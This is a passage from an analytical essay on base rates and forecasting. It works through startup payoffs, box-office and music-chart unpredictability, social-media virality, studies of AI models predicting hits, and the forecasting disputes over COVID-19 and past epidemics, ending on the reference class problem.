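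Hall and Woodward (2010) estimated what this risk costs founders in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*. Founders of American companies with venture funding received an average of $5.8 million when they sold the company or took it public, but almost three quarters received nothing and a few received over a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward calculated the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum a founder would value as much as the gamble, after allowing for the salary from a normal job. For someone with ordinary risk aversion and savings of $188,000, it was slightly more than zero.

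Investors and founders should therefore give the same base rate different weight. A fund can largely ignore the fact that most startups fail if it buys enough of them at reasonable prices. A founder who can't risk failing should take it very seriously, even if the expected payoff is in the millions. Graham accepts this difference. He sold his own startup, Viaweb, for $50 million, and says that Y Combinator lets founders decide whether to aim for a giant company or sell early for much less.

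## Hit films, songs and books: when nothing known beforehand identifies the winner

Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, defends people who are blamed for failing to foresee a hit, such as the publishers who rejected a book that became a bestseller. Those who thought Elvis Presley or the Beatles unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, Denrell argues, because the evidence at the time probably pointed that way. Someone who predicted that the Beatles would outsell everybody would have been right without good grounds.

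The defense works only if nobody could have told the winners from the flops beforehand. If the future bestseller looked much like 500 other manuscripts, the base rate was the best forecast for all of them, and the publisher who missed the bestseller had bad luck. If it differed in some way that predicts sales, the publisher ignored evidence. We can tell which happened from data on hits and flops together, but not from one bestseller.

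### What stars do for a film

*Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) analyzed 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In 1982–84 dollars, the average film took $17.0 million at the North American box office, but the median film took only $6.9 million. Assuming the studio keeps half the revenue, the median film lost $3.8 million in theaters before advertising, and only about the top 22% broke even.

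Film revenues above $40 million fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.91, so a film that has taken $40 million has about a 27% chance of reaching $80 million. An exponent below 2 implies infinite variance, and De Vany and Walls conclude that revenue forecasts have "zero precision".

This conclusion is too strong. By their count, only about 8% of films took more than $40 million. That is roughly 160 films in this sample, so the exponent has a standard error of about 0.15 and its true value could easily be above 2. More importantly, a heavy tail means that outcomes are very unequal, and unequal outcomes can still be predictable. Wealth has a heavy tail too, but it is easy to predict that this month's billionaires will still be rich next month.

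The better evidence is how much a film's known features help identify a hit. De Vany and Walls counted a film as having a star if an actor, director, writer or producer appeared on one of two industry lists.

| | Without a star | With a star |
|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 1,689 | 326 |
| Median budget | $9.7 million | $22.8 million |
| Median revenue | $4.9 million | $32.5 million |
| Median revenue divided by budget | 0.59 | 1.36 |
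| Tail exponent for revenue | 2.26 | 1.72 |

So films with stars tend to earn much more, and their revenues have a heavier tail. With these exponents, a film that has taken $40 million has about a 6% chance of reaching $200 million if it has a star, and 3% if it doesn't. After De Vany and Walls adjusted for budget, genre and a few other features, having a star was still associated with a 13-percentage-point higher chance of taking at least $50 million. They caution that the star may not be the cause, because well-known actors are offered better projects. When they tested the stars individually, only 19 had a significant association with hits. Some of those may be false positives, since at the 10% significance level they used, about five of every 100 stars with no effect would show a significant positive association by chance.

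Profits are much harder to predict. A film needs revenue of about twice its budget to break even in theaters, so even the typical film with a star lost money there. Star presence, genre, rating, year and whether the film was a sequel together explained only 11.8% of the variation in profit. De Vany and Walls remark that if profits were predictable, everyone would make them. But a star who reliably fills theaters can ask for a higher fee, which reduces the film's profit, so the low predictability of profit is weak evidence that audiences are unpredictable.

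They compare *Waterworld*, which had Kevin Costner, a $175 million budget and more than 2,000 screens, with *Home Alone*, which had no stars and opened on about half as many screens but earned nearly four times as much. The comparison shows that a big budget and a star don't guarantee a hit, but it can't show how often such results occur, because the two films were picked for being surprising.

### Eight markets with the same songs

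Film records have a more basic limitation. Each film is released only once, so we can't tell from the records whether *Home Alone* would succeed again if it opened in an identical world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied this question with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars, and could download the ones they liked.

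The researchers randomly assigned people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to these particular listeners, by its share of downloads in the independent group.

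In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality as the average difference in market share between two songs in the same world, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in one song's market share between two worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured the same difference between the halves.

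Seeing the counts made songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In each experiment, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and songs' shares varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the counts also determined the order of the list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Measured by market share, the best songs were the least predictable, because a good song might be merely popular in one world and dominant in another.

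A simple model shows how the results could differ so much between worlds with the same songs and indistinguishable participants. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener downloads one of them, choosing each song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If that listener chooses song A, A now has two of the three downloads, and the second listener chooses A with probability 2/3. Each download makes the next listener more likely to choose the same song, and in the long run A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In a fifth of all worlds, one of the two songs ends up with more than 90% of the downloads. If 1,000 listeners chose independently, A's share would nearly always be between 45% and 55%.

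No scout could predict the winner in this model, because nothing about the songs affects which one wins. But afterwards the winner would look like the public's obvious favorite, and someone would surely offer reasons for its success.

Real listeners also have tastes of their own. If nine listeners in ten copy an earlier download and the tenth follows their own taste, the songs' shares of downloads eventually return to what independent listeners would choose, but very slowly. The effect of an early lead shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of downloads, so halving the effect takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many downloads. If only half of the listeners copy, halving it takes four times as many. A film that has a week or two to attract an audience may leave cinemas before such a correction happens.

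*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites Van de Rijt's reanalysis of the original experiment, which gives some evidence that songs' popularity moved closer to their quality as downloads accumulated. In the paper's own calculations, when the site ranked the songs by downloads, the choices of the first 30 or so participants predicted later popularity better than quality did, but quality was the better predictor with the random grid.

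Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with language models. They gave 168,480 simulated listeners, run on 13 models, the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs and let each recommend up to four. Models that answer without a separate reasoning step were more than twice as unpredictable as the human participants, while reasoning models were on average only slightly more so. More capable models generally followed the crowd less. The comparison with people is rough because the models read lyrics and the people heard music. But even though the researchers knew which model made every choice within each world, they could not tell from this which songs would win.

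Salganik and colleagues think experts fail to predict hits because the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, not because the experts are incompetent. This is a conjecture about real markets, which the experiment did not include. They expect social influence to be much stronger in those markets, where marketing and media attention add to word of mouth. However, a record company can pay to give a song an early lead, which nobody in the experiment could do.

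### Quality, marketing and the limits of rich data

Quality and marketing matter, but it is harder to tell how much they narrow the range of outcomes. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, using 852 million posts from February 2015 that contained links. They fitted statistical models to data from the first three weeks and predicted how many times users would repost each link in the last week.

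Their measure of success was

R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − outcome)² / Σ(average − outcome)².

Predicting the average for every post, which is the base rate here, gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give an R² of 1. If success is partly skill (any stable property of the post or its author) and partly luck, the best possible R² is the share of the variance in success that skill accounts for.

| Information used | R² |
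|---|---|
| Content of the link, including how earlier posts of the same link did | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | about 0.2 |
| The user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million posts with complete data | 0.48 |

Past success alone predicted almost as well as everything else combined. So success depended heavily on the person with the audience and hardly at all on the measured content. This is somewhat useful to marketing departments, which can pay for an audience. A predictor with an R² of 0.48 is much better than the base rate, even though it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

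Martin and colleagues also describe an earlier Twitter model with what amounts to excellent calibration but limited resolution. Its average predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² of 0.98), but it explained only about a third of the variance in individual cases.

To find out how much of the remaining error was luck, the researchers simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew everything about each post in advance. When all posts were equally contagious, knowing who had started each one gave an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the R² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor knew each post's exact contagiousness. This is probably because more contagious posts can spread further, so chance has more effect on where they stop. Errors in estimating contagiousness lowered the R² further.

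These exact limits depend on a simplified network, and R² is sensitive to a few extreme cases. The figure for content also doesn't show that content matters little, because the models' inputs included the website, the general subject and some words from the title, but no measure of whether a story was moving or a joke was funny.

Many studies that report better predictions wait until a post has started to spread, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". Peeking helps a theater decide whether to keep a film for another week, but it doesn't help a studio decide which film to make. One of De Vany and Walls's findings has the same weakness. The factor most strongly associated with a hit was a run of at least ten weeks, which they take as proof that the audience decides. But theaters keep showing films that sell tickets, so a long run is partly a measure of the film's success.

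Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025), in *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, found that they could predict which memes would go viral much better after tracking them for a few hours. They collected 46,578 memes and classed about 5% as viral. They scored each model by its precision averaged over all levels of recall, so random guessing would score about 0.05. Their best model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes and 0.80 after seven hours. The early predictions relied mostly on the author and the community, and the later ones increasingly on how fast the meme was spreading. Models that used only the content continued to score low, including some that were given a language model's descriptions of the pictures and text.

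### Can AI pick hits?

AI-generated music allows an unusually clean test of whether a song's content predicts its popularity, because the songs have no famous singer or record label behind them. In *APEX*, Husain and Herremans (2026) trained a model on the audio of about 211,000 such songs. On songs not used in training, its predictions correlated at 0.35 with a popularity score based on streams and at 0.41 with one based on likes. They explained about 12% and 17% of the variance, so the sound carries some information about popularity. But the scores barely separate hits from other popular songs, because they depend on rank. A song more popular than 99% of the others scores 97, and the most popular song of all scores 100, however many more streams it has.

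In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank new releases on a large entertainment platform. The films came out at least six months after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the results. The best model, a large version of Llama 3.1, named the most popular film 28% more often than a simpler system that looked for films resembling recent hits, and about 2.6 times as often as a random ordering. The paper doesn't give the absolute accuracy, which could still be low if the lists were long. The model beat the simpler system at this task only when the researchers included the cast, the crew and the cast's awards. As on Twitter, the most useful information seems to have been people's past success.

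Newer models may well do better, but testing them on old hits would exaggerate their ability. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models judge something's popularity largely by how often it appeared in their training data, and past hits appear very often. A model's preferences are no substitute for a forecast either. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models compared acclaimed but obscure films with commercial successes that critics had ignored, and preferred the acclaimed film in 66% to 88% of pairs.

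### Why someone who called a hit may be a poor forecaster

Somebody usually did predict the surprise hit, but that person may be a poor guide to the next one. In the *Wall Street Journal* survey that Denrell and Fang analyzed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the forecasters who correctly called extreme outcomes tended to be worse overall. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that the researchers took forecasts by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. One economist correctly called six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but also had the worst overall record. Denrell reports that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

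Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey after correctly predicting high inflation. He had visited a company that couldn't make enough $250 jeans to meet demand, and concluded that people must have money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A simple model reproduces the selection behind this result. Suppose the success of songs follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a song is a hit if it scores above 2, as 23 songs in 1,000 do. Two scouts get the same impression of each song, which has a correlation of 0.3 with its success. The careful scout follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice and multiplies each impression by 0.3 to predict the song's success. The bold scout uses the impression itself as the prediction.

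The careful scout predicts a hit only if a song makes an impression of 6.7 standard deviations, which practically never happens. The bold scout predicts 23 hits per 1,000 songs and is right about two of them. Yet the careful scout has the lower mean squared error, 0.91 compared with 1.40. The bold scout is the worse forecaster despite being the only one who ever predicts a hit, much as the extremist in the forecaster's dilemma did best on the highest outcomes.

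A record company might still want the bold scout's list, because 9% of the songs on it become hits, about four times the base rate. It would do equally well by asking the careful scout to rank the songs and taking the top 23, because the two scouts have the same information and differ only in how far they trust it.

The result reverses if forecasters differ more in knowledge than in boldness. A third scout who was as careful as the first, but whose impressions correlated 0.95 with success, would predict about 18 hits per 1,000 songs and be right about most of them. If every scout were careful, only the well-informed ones would call a hit, so calling one would be a sign of skill. Denrell accepts that success indicates ability in fields where luck plays a small part, such as sprinting and, he thinks, retail. The Music Lab results suggest that luck plays a larger part in pop music.

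Two hits are better evidence of competence than one, but not by as much as it seems, because success tends to raise the chance of later success, as Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) point out in *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*. A scout with one famous discovery will hear from better bands and get more money to promote them. To judge how well the scout picks songs, the record company would need a dated list of every song the scout recommended or turned down, including the many that nobody remembers.

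## Pandemics: most outbreaks fade, and a few do not

In January 2020, as news spread of an unfamiliar pneumonia in Wuhan, China, a forecaster could have cited either of two base rates. One was that most outbreaks of new diseases end before they kill many people. SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2003, killed at most 916, and the related MERS had killed 858 by April 2020 (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*). The other was that severe pandemics recur, and anyone who lives long enough will probably see one. Both rates were correct, just as a fund can expect most of its startups to fail and still expect a big success somewhere in the portfolio.

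### How often severe epidemics occur

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. (They stopped there because vaccines and drugs ended many of the later ones.) They measured how intense each one was:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population).

The Spanish flu of 1918–20 killed 5.7 of every 1,000 people in the world per year. By contrast, 244 of the 395 epidemics, or 62%, stayed below 0.001 per 1,000 per year, which would be about 8,000 deaths a year today. Marani and colleagues fitted a relative of the Pareto distribution to the others. On their fit, the share of all epidemics with an intensity of at least i deaths per 1,000 is

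0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

The shares in the table come from this formula. The average waiting times come from the paper and depend on how many epidemics broke out each year from 2000 to 2019.

| Intensity (deaths per 1,000 per year) | Share of epidemics at least this intense | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (COVID-19 as recorded by mid-2021) | 2.6% | 59 years |
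| 2.63 (COVID-19 if nobody had tried to stop it) | 0.6% | 209 years |
| 5.7 (Spanish flu) | 0.35% | 400 years |

A new epidemic of the kind in this record has less than a 3% chance of matching COVID-19, but someone who lives to 100 has an 82% chance of seeing one that does. Marani and colleagues give a lifetime chance of 38% because they use the second row, which assumes eight times as many deaths. That factor comes from models of uncontrolled spread in some countries, so it is only a rough guess for the world.

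The yearly chance of an epidemic like the Spanish flu also changes. It was about 1.1% around 1918 and 0.25% in the two decades before COVID-19. Marani and colleagues warn that it could triple in the coming decades if environmental change keeps exposing people to new animal diseases.

### How bad the worst ones are

Cirillo and Taleb studied the death tolls, rather than the intensity, of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Four epidemics (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the Spanish flu and AIDS) account for about 82% of the deaths in their table. The table includes COVID-19 with the 133,500 deaths it had caused by April 2020, not far above the median. Countries have now reported more than 7 million deaths from it.

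To estimate the tail, Cirillo and Taleb used the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their result corresponds to a Pareto exponent α of 0.62 and so to an infinite average, which is impossible here because a disease can't kill more people than there are. They dealt with this by transforming each toll Y into

φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world population. For all the tolls in the record, φ(Y) is practically the same as Y, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They could therefore fit an unbounded distribution to the transformed tolls and convert the result back into a finite average. For epidemics above the threshold it came to 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data. The estimate is higher because 25 epidemics probably don't include the worst that could happen.

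Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail parameter, 1/α, from only 25 epidemics. Their estimate is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so a true value below 1, which would make the average finite without any transformation, is quite possible. The estimate stayed above 1 when they changed the death tolls at random by up to 20% and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. But these checks only address errors in the historical records, and another 2,500 years of history might have produced very different large epidemics. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyzed the data and found that distributions without a fat tail could explain them equally well, though a few epidemics caused most of the deaths whichever distribution is right.

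### January to March 2020

The evidence about the new virus changed quickly. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on January 13. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) said Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. On January 20 Chinese officials confirmed that it did, and on January 23 the government locked down Wuhan. By January 30, when the WHO declared an international emergency, 18 other countries had cases. Early estimates of the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune, were mostly between 2 and 3. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1.

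A forecaster who started from 2.6% would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 to reach an even chance. Neither the reproduction number nor the exported cases could supply that alone, since SARS had a similar reproduction number and had also reached many countries, and health workers stopped it. The size of the outbreak was more informative. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) quotes a February 6 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which she reported 24,324 confirmed cases in China, compared with about 8,000 in the entire SARS outbreak. Piper added that Wuhan's hospitals could test only the most severe cases, so the true number was probably much higher.

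Most forecasters and much of the press stayed calm. The American stock market reached a record high on February 12. On February 20, Tetlock's superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 3% chance of 200,000 cases within a month, and the total exceeded that. Vox had tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." The Daily Beast complained that the virus dominated the headlines while flu was the real threat. Scott Alexander chose these examples to criticize the press in his Slate Star Codex essay, so they aren't evidence of how common such statements were.

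By March 2020 some experts wanted to act without waiting for better counts. On March 11 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said at a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health press conference (2020) that every place in the United States either knew it had many cases or hadn't looked for them. Six days later the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned of a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" in *A fiasco in the making* (2020). Lipsitch agreed in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19* (2020) that the data were poor, but he did not think this was a reason to hold back.

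### Why last month's count is a poor guide

Piper's article said that the coronavirus had killed fewer people than flu did in January. That was true, but flu deaths don't keep doubling for months. Suppose a new disease kills 1% as many people as flu this week, and its weekly deaths double every week while flu's stay level. Its weekly deaths will exceed flu's in less than seven weeks, because seven doublings multiply a number by 128.

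The February 6 figures show how fast the count was growing. Of the 24,324 cases, 3,887 were new that day, so the total had risen by 19% from 20,437. At that rate it doubles every

ln 2 / ln 1.19 ≈ 4 days.

Thirty days of such growth would multiply the count of 24,324 by about 186, giving 4.5 million cases on March 7. The actual world total that day was about 100,000, because China's lockdown had slowed the spread. Extending the curve gave a forecast that was too high by a factor of 45, while assuming the count would stay the same gave one that was too low by a factor of four.

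The world total was also misleading because it made the epidemic appear to be slowing down. On February 20 it stood at about 76,000, but only about 1,000 of those cases were outside China, and the Chinese count was leveling off near 80,000. For the world total to reach 200,000 in a month, cases elsewhere had to grow about 120-fold, doubling roughly every four days. China's count had grown about that fast two weeks earlier.

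Ioannidis asked on March 17 whether it was realistic or "bad science fiction" that America's 68 deaths would grow to 680, 6,800, 68,000 and beyond. By April 17 the toll was 39,581, according to Science-Based Medicine, a site very critical of Ioannidis. That is about nine doublings, or one every three and a half days. Deaths lag behind infections by roughly three weeks, so most of the first few thousand people to die had probably caught the virus by the time he wrote. But he was right to ask where the growth would stop. Another month at that pace would have killed 23 million Americans, but by April 17 the toll was rising by 6% a day, doubling every 12 days.

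Small errors in the growth rate matter a great deal. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, used the simple model

X = X₀ × e^(rt),

where X₀ is the starting number, r the growth rate and t the time. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10% or 20% a day. After 60 days the number has grown either 403-fold or 163,000-fold, an average of about 82,000-fold. A forecaster who plugs in the middle rate of 15% gets only 8,100-fold, a tenth of the true average. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the expected number of deaths.

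It can also produce a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that r exceeds any value s is e^(−λs), so that large growth rates are rare. Growth by more than a factor of x requires r to be above (ln x)/t, which has the probability

e^(−λ(ln x)/t) = x^(−λ/t).

This is a Pareto distribution with α = λ/t, so the tail gets heavier the longer the growth continues. Real epidemics stop growing exponentially when people become immune or change their behavior, so the formula doesn't hold indefinitely. But it helps explain why most outbreaks stay small while a few become enormous.

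### A failure of prediction or of decision

Alexander argues that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February, and that the worse failure was how people acted on their uncertainty. Because a pandemic was unproven, they behaved as if it would not happen. He asks what probability of a pandemic the journalists and their experts meant by "probably not". If they meant 10%, he thinks the headline should have been a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people.

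He illustrates the difference with a survey about freezing one's brain after death in the hope of revival. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in it gave 15%. So the two groups made similar forecasts but differed in what they thought a small chance was worth.

Alexander praises Piper for telling readers to prepare, even though she wrongly predicted that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic". He also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged preparation for COVID-19 in February 2020 and had issued a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, when the feared global epidemic did not happen.

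The cost/loss rule supports part of this argument. Suppose that in mid-February the chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans was 3% (an invented figure), and that early spending on tests and masks would prevent a tenth of the deaths. That spending would save 0.03 × 0.1 × 500,000 = 1,500 lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use, this justifies spending up to $15 billion. Under these assumptions, it would have been a mistake to buy nothing because the chance was only 3%.

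For expensive measures, the forecast matters more than Alexander allows. A shutdown that cuts American output by a tenth costs about $175 billion a month. If the chance of disaster is 3%, even a shutdown that prevented every death would be worth only $150 billion. At 10%, it would be worth $500 billion, enough to justify nearly three months of shutdown. Alexander calls Tetlock's system close to the best anyone could do, but he also doubts that anybody should have put the chance of a disaster outside China below 10%. The forecasters were asked whether cases would reach 200,000 by March 20, and a slow pandemic could have missed that mark. But if 10% was right for a disaster, there may also have been a failure of prediction. *A failure of prediction?*, a pseudonymous reply, argues that there was and calls the forecasts below 5% unnecessarily bad.

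Alexander also takes his examples of good judgment from people who turned out to be right about COVID-19, and he doesn't report what probabilities they gave at the time. He suggests they agreed with the experts about the odds and reacted better, but some may have thought a pandemic was more likely than the experts did.

The situations described earlier apply to different people in these months. Someone who gave a pandemic a 2% or 3% chance in the first days of January, before there was evidence that the virus spread between people, mostly had bad luck. Someone who still compared the death toll with flu's in late February was ignoring evidence. An official who accepted that a pandemic had a small chance of happening and didn't order tests made the wrong decision.

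### The dispute between Ioannidis and Taleb

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published a debate between Taleb and Ioannidis on pandemic forecasting. According to the institute's summary (2020), both thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected in principle to basing decisions on a single number.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, listed predictions that had gone wrong, most of them far too high.

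| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| New York might need 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients in hospital on April 10 |
| Tennessee would need 15,500 beds | Within days, the model's own projection fell to 1,232 |
| Georgia could have more than 23,000 deaths within a month of reopening | 896 deaths |
| Swine flu would kill 3,100 to 65,000 people in Britain in 2009 | 457 deaths |

They argued that acting on such forecasts also causes deaths. Hospitals delayed cancer treatment to keep beds free, people with heart attacks stayed at home, and officials moved thousands of infected patients into nursing homes. They cited an estimate that prolonged lockdowns would cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

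Taleb and colleagues replied that a forecast which changes people's behavior can't be judged by what happens afterwards. This is a fair defense of the New York figure but not of the Georgia forecast, which was about what would happen if restrictions ended. Later tests also support Ioannidis's complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models were no more accurate than a forecast of no change. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time during some periods of rapid growth.

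However, Ioannidis and colleagues declared one failure too soon. Their table of mistaken forecasts included a prediction that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. They counted it as mistaken because daily deaths had fallen in June, but daily deaths rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on September 22.

The two sides also disagreed about Cirillo and Taleb's dataset of 72 epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues saw an "astounding selection bias" in it, because thousands of outbreaks might have killed more than 1,000 people and most had left no record. The dataset included no epidemic that began in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920. Taleb and colleagues answered that a study of extremes must select extreme events. They drew random sets of 30 epidemics and found similar tails each time.

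Each side seems to be right about a different question. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail above 200,000 deaths, which missing small outbreaks hardly affect. But those missing outbreaks greatly affect the chance that a new outbreak will pass 200,000 deaths. In the dataset, 25 of 72 epidemics did, or 35%. If there were really 2,000 outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths, and only those 25 passed 200,000, the chance is 1.25%. Drawing random subsets of the famous epidemics can't show how many others historians missed.

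The argument over precaution began with Ioannidis's *A fiasco in the making*, which Taleb and colleagues read as saying that governments should wait for more evidence. They thought uncertainty was a reason to act, just as passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should get off while the plane is still on the ground. They also rejected comparisons between the virus and car accidents, because one infection leads to others, while a crash doesn't cause more crashes the next day.

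Ioannidis and colleagues called this a distortion and said that an immediate lockdown "certainly makes sense" when 50 million deaths are possible. They said the March article had set out two scenarios, 10,000 American deaths and 40 million deaths worldwide, to show how little anyone knew. That describes its main point fairly, but Ioannidis wasn't neutral between the scenarios. He wrote that he did not espouse the pessimistic one, and he got the 10,000 figure by assuming, without giving a reason, that only 1% of Americans would catch the virus.

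His side's best reply is that protection can cost too much, as fire insurance would if it cost more than the house. If the possibility of disaster were enough, they argued, California should be evacuated whenever the ground shakes. And since a worse scenario can always be imagined, a government must still decide whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance. Taleb and colleagues answered that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the average loss cannot be estimated reliably or the loss may be total. They added that much of the economic damage would have happened anyway, since restaurants in Sweden lost many customers without a lockdown.

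By the summer the main disagreement was about when to relax. Ioannidis and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios should count for less as data accumulated. Taleb and colleagues replied that the distribution's scale might change but not its tail. Ioannidis's side seems closer to the truth here, because the tail describes epidemics in general, and a good estimate of one virus's fatality rate shows which part of the distribution that virus belongs to. A virus that kills under 1% of those it infects can't repeat the Black Death unless it mutates. But nobody had a good estimate in February, when precautions were least disruptive.

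The two sides recommended many of the same measures, including masks, fewer large gatherings and less travel. Taleb and colleagues described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to control borders and superspreading events early, and thought they could help temporarily. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that single forecasts are nearly useless but said forecasting a whole distribution is "really hard".

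### Alarms that faded and the cost of always acting

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that seemed related to the virus of 1918. The American government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped because several hundred had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. There was no epidemic. Making the vaccine was reasonable, given the harm another pandemic like that of 1918 would have done. But there had been no outbreak beyond the base in the eight months before vaccination began, so the government ignored evidence that the danger was fading when it started vaccinating people instead of storing the doses and waiting.

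The swine flu of 2009 did become a pandemic. Cirillo and Taleb's table lists between 152,000 and 575,000 deaths worldwide, so it was a false alarm only compared with what people had feared. In Britain, even the low end of the forecast for deaths was nearly seven times too high, probably because the planners used the wrong reference class. Doctors see the sickest patients first, and a fatality rate based on those patients is too high for everyone infected.

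Predictions about Ebola were wrong in both directions. Nuzzo (2016) recalls in *Pandemic* that experts had thought it could cause only limited outbreaks. This base rate failed when the virus reached crowded West African cities in 2014. American health officials then warned that there could be a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander suggests that such warnings may have helped to contain the epidemic. That is possible, but we can't defend every alarm this way, because then no alarm could count as false.

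H5N1 bird flu is harder to judge. It first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. Between 2003 and mid-2025, countries reported nearly 1,000 human cases, about half of them fatal, but no sustained spread between people. Twenty-eight years without an H5N1 pandemic are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 10%, so they don't show that the risk is negligible. The virus has also been spreading among American dairy cows since 2024, so its earlier record may no longer be a good guide.

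Whether it is worth treating every outbreak as the next pandemic depends on how much each response costs. On Marani and colleagues' figures, about one epidemic in 164 would become as intense as an uncontrolled COVID-19. Suppose such a pandemic would cost the world a hypothetical $20 trillion and an early response would always prevent it. Responding to every epidemic is then worthwhile only if each response costs less than about $120 billion. That would easily cover surveillance, tests and a prototype vaccine. But a shutdown that cut world output by a tenth for one month would cost about $900 billion. The world would need a shutdown roughly every 15 months, and would spend about $150 trillion for each $20 trillion pandemic it prevented.

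The cost would rise further as laboratories got better at finding small outbreaks, as Ioannidis and colleagues also warn. Governments can avoid most of this cost by starting with cheap measures and adding expensive ones only as the evidence grows. Under the same assumptions, an outbreak with a 10% chance of becoming such a pandemic would justify spending up to $2 trillion, enough for about two months of shutdown.

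## Choosing the reference class, and when data can settle the choice

Ioannidis and Taleb disagreed partly about which past epidemics to count. A base rate from famous epidemics and one from all outbreaks can both be correct, and a new outbreak may belong to both classes.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only 10 of them paid. Of the attendees, 10 were former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. One attendee, Alfred, is both a former scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% if we class him as a former scout and 33% if we class him as a Canadian. He is the only Canadian former scout, so combining the two classes doesn't help. The *reference class problem*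 is that a case belongs to several classes with different base rates, and the rates don't show which class to use.

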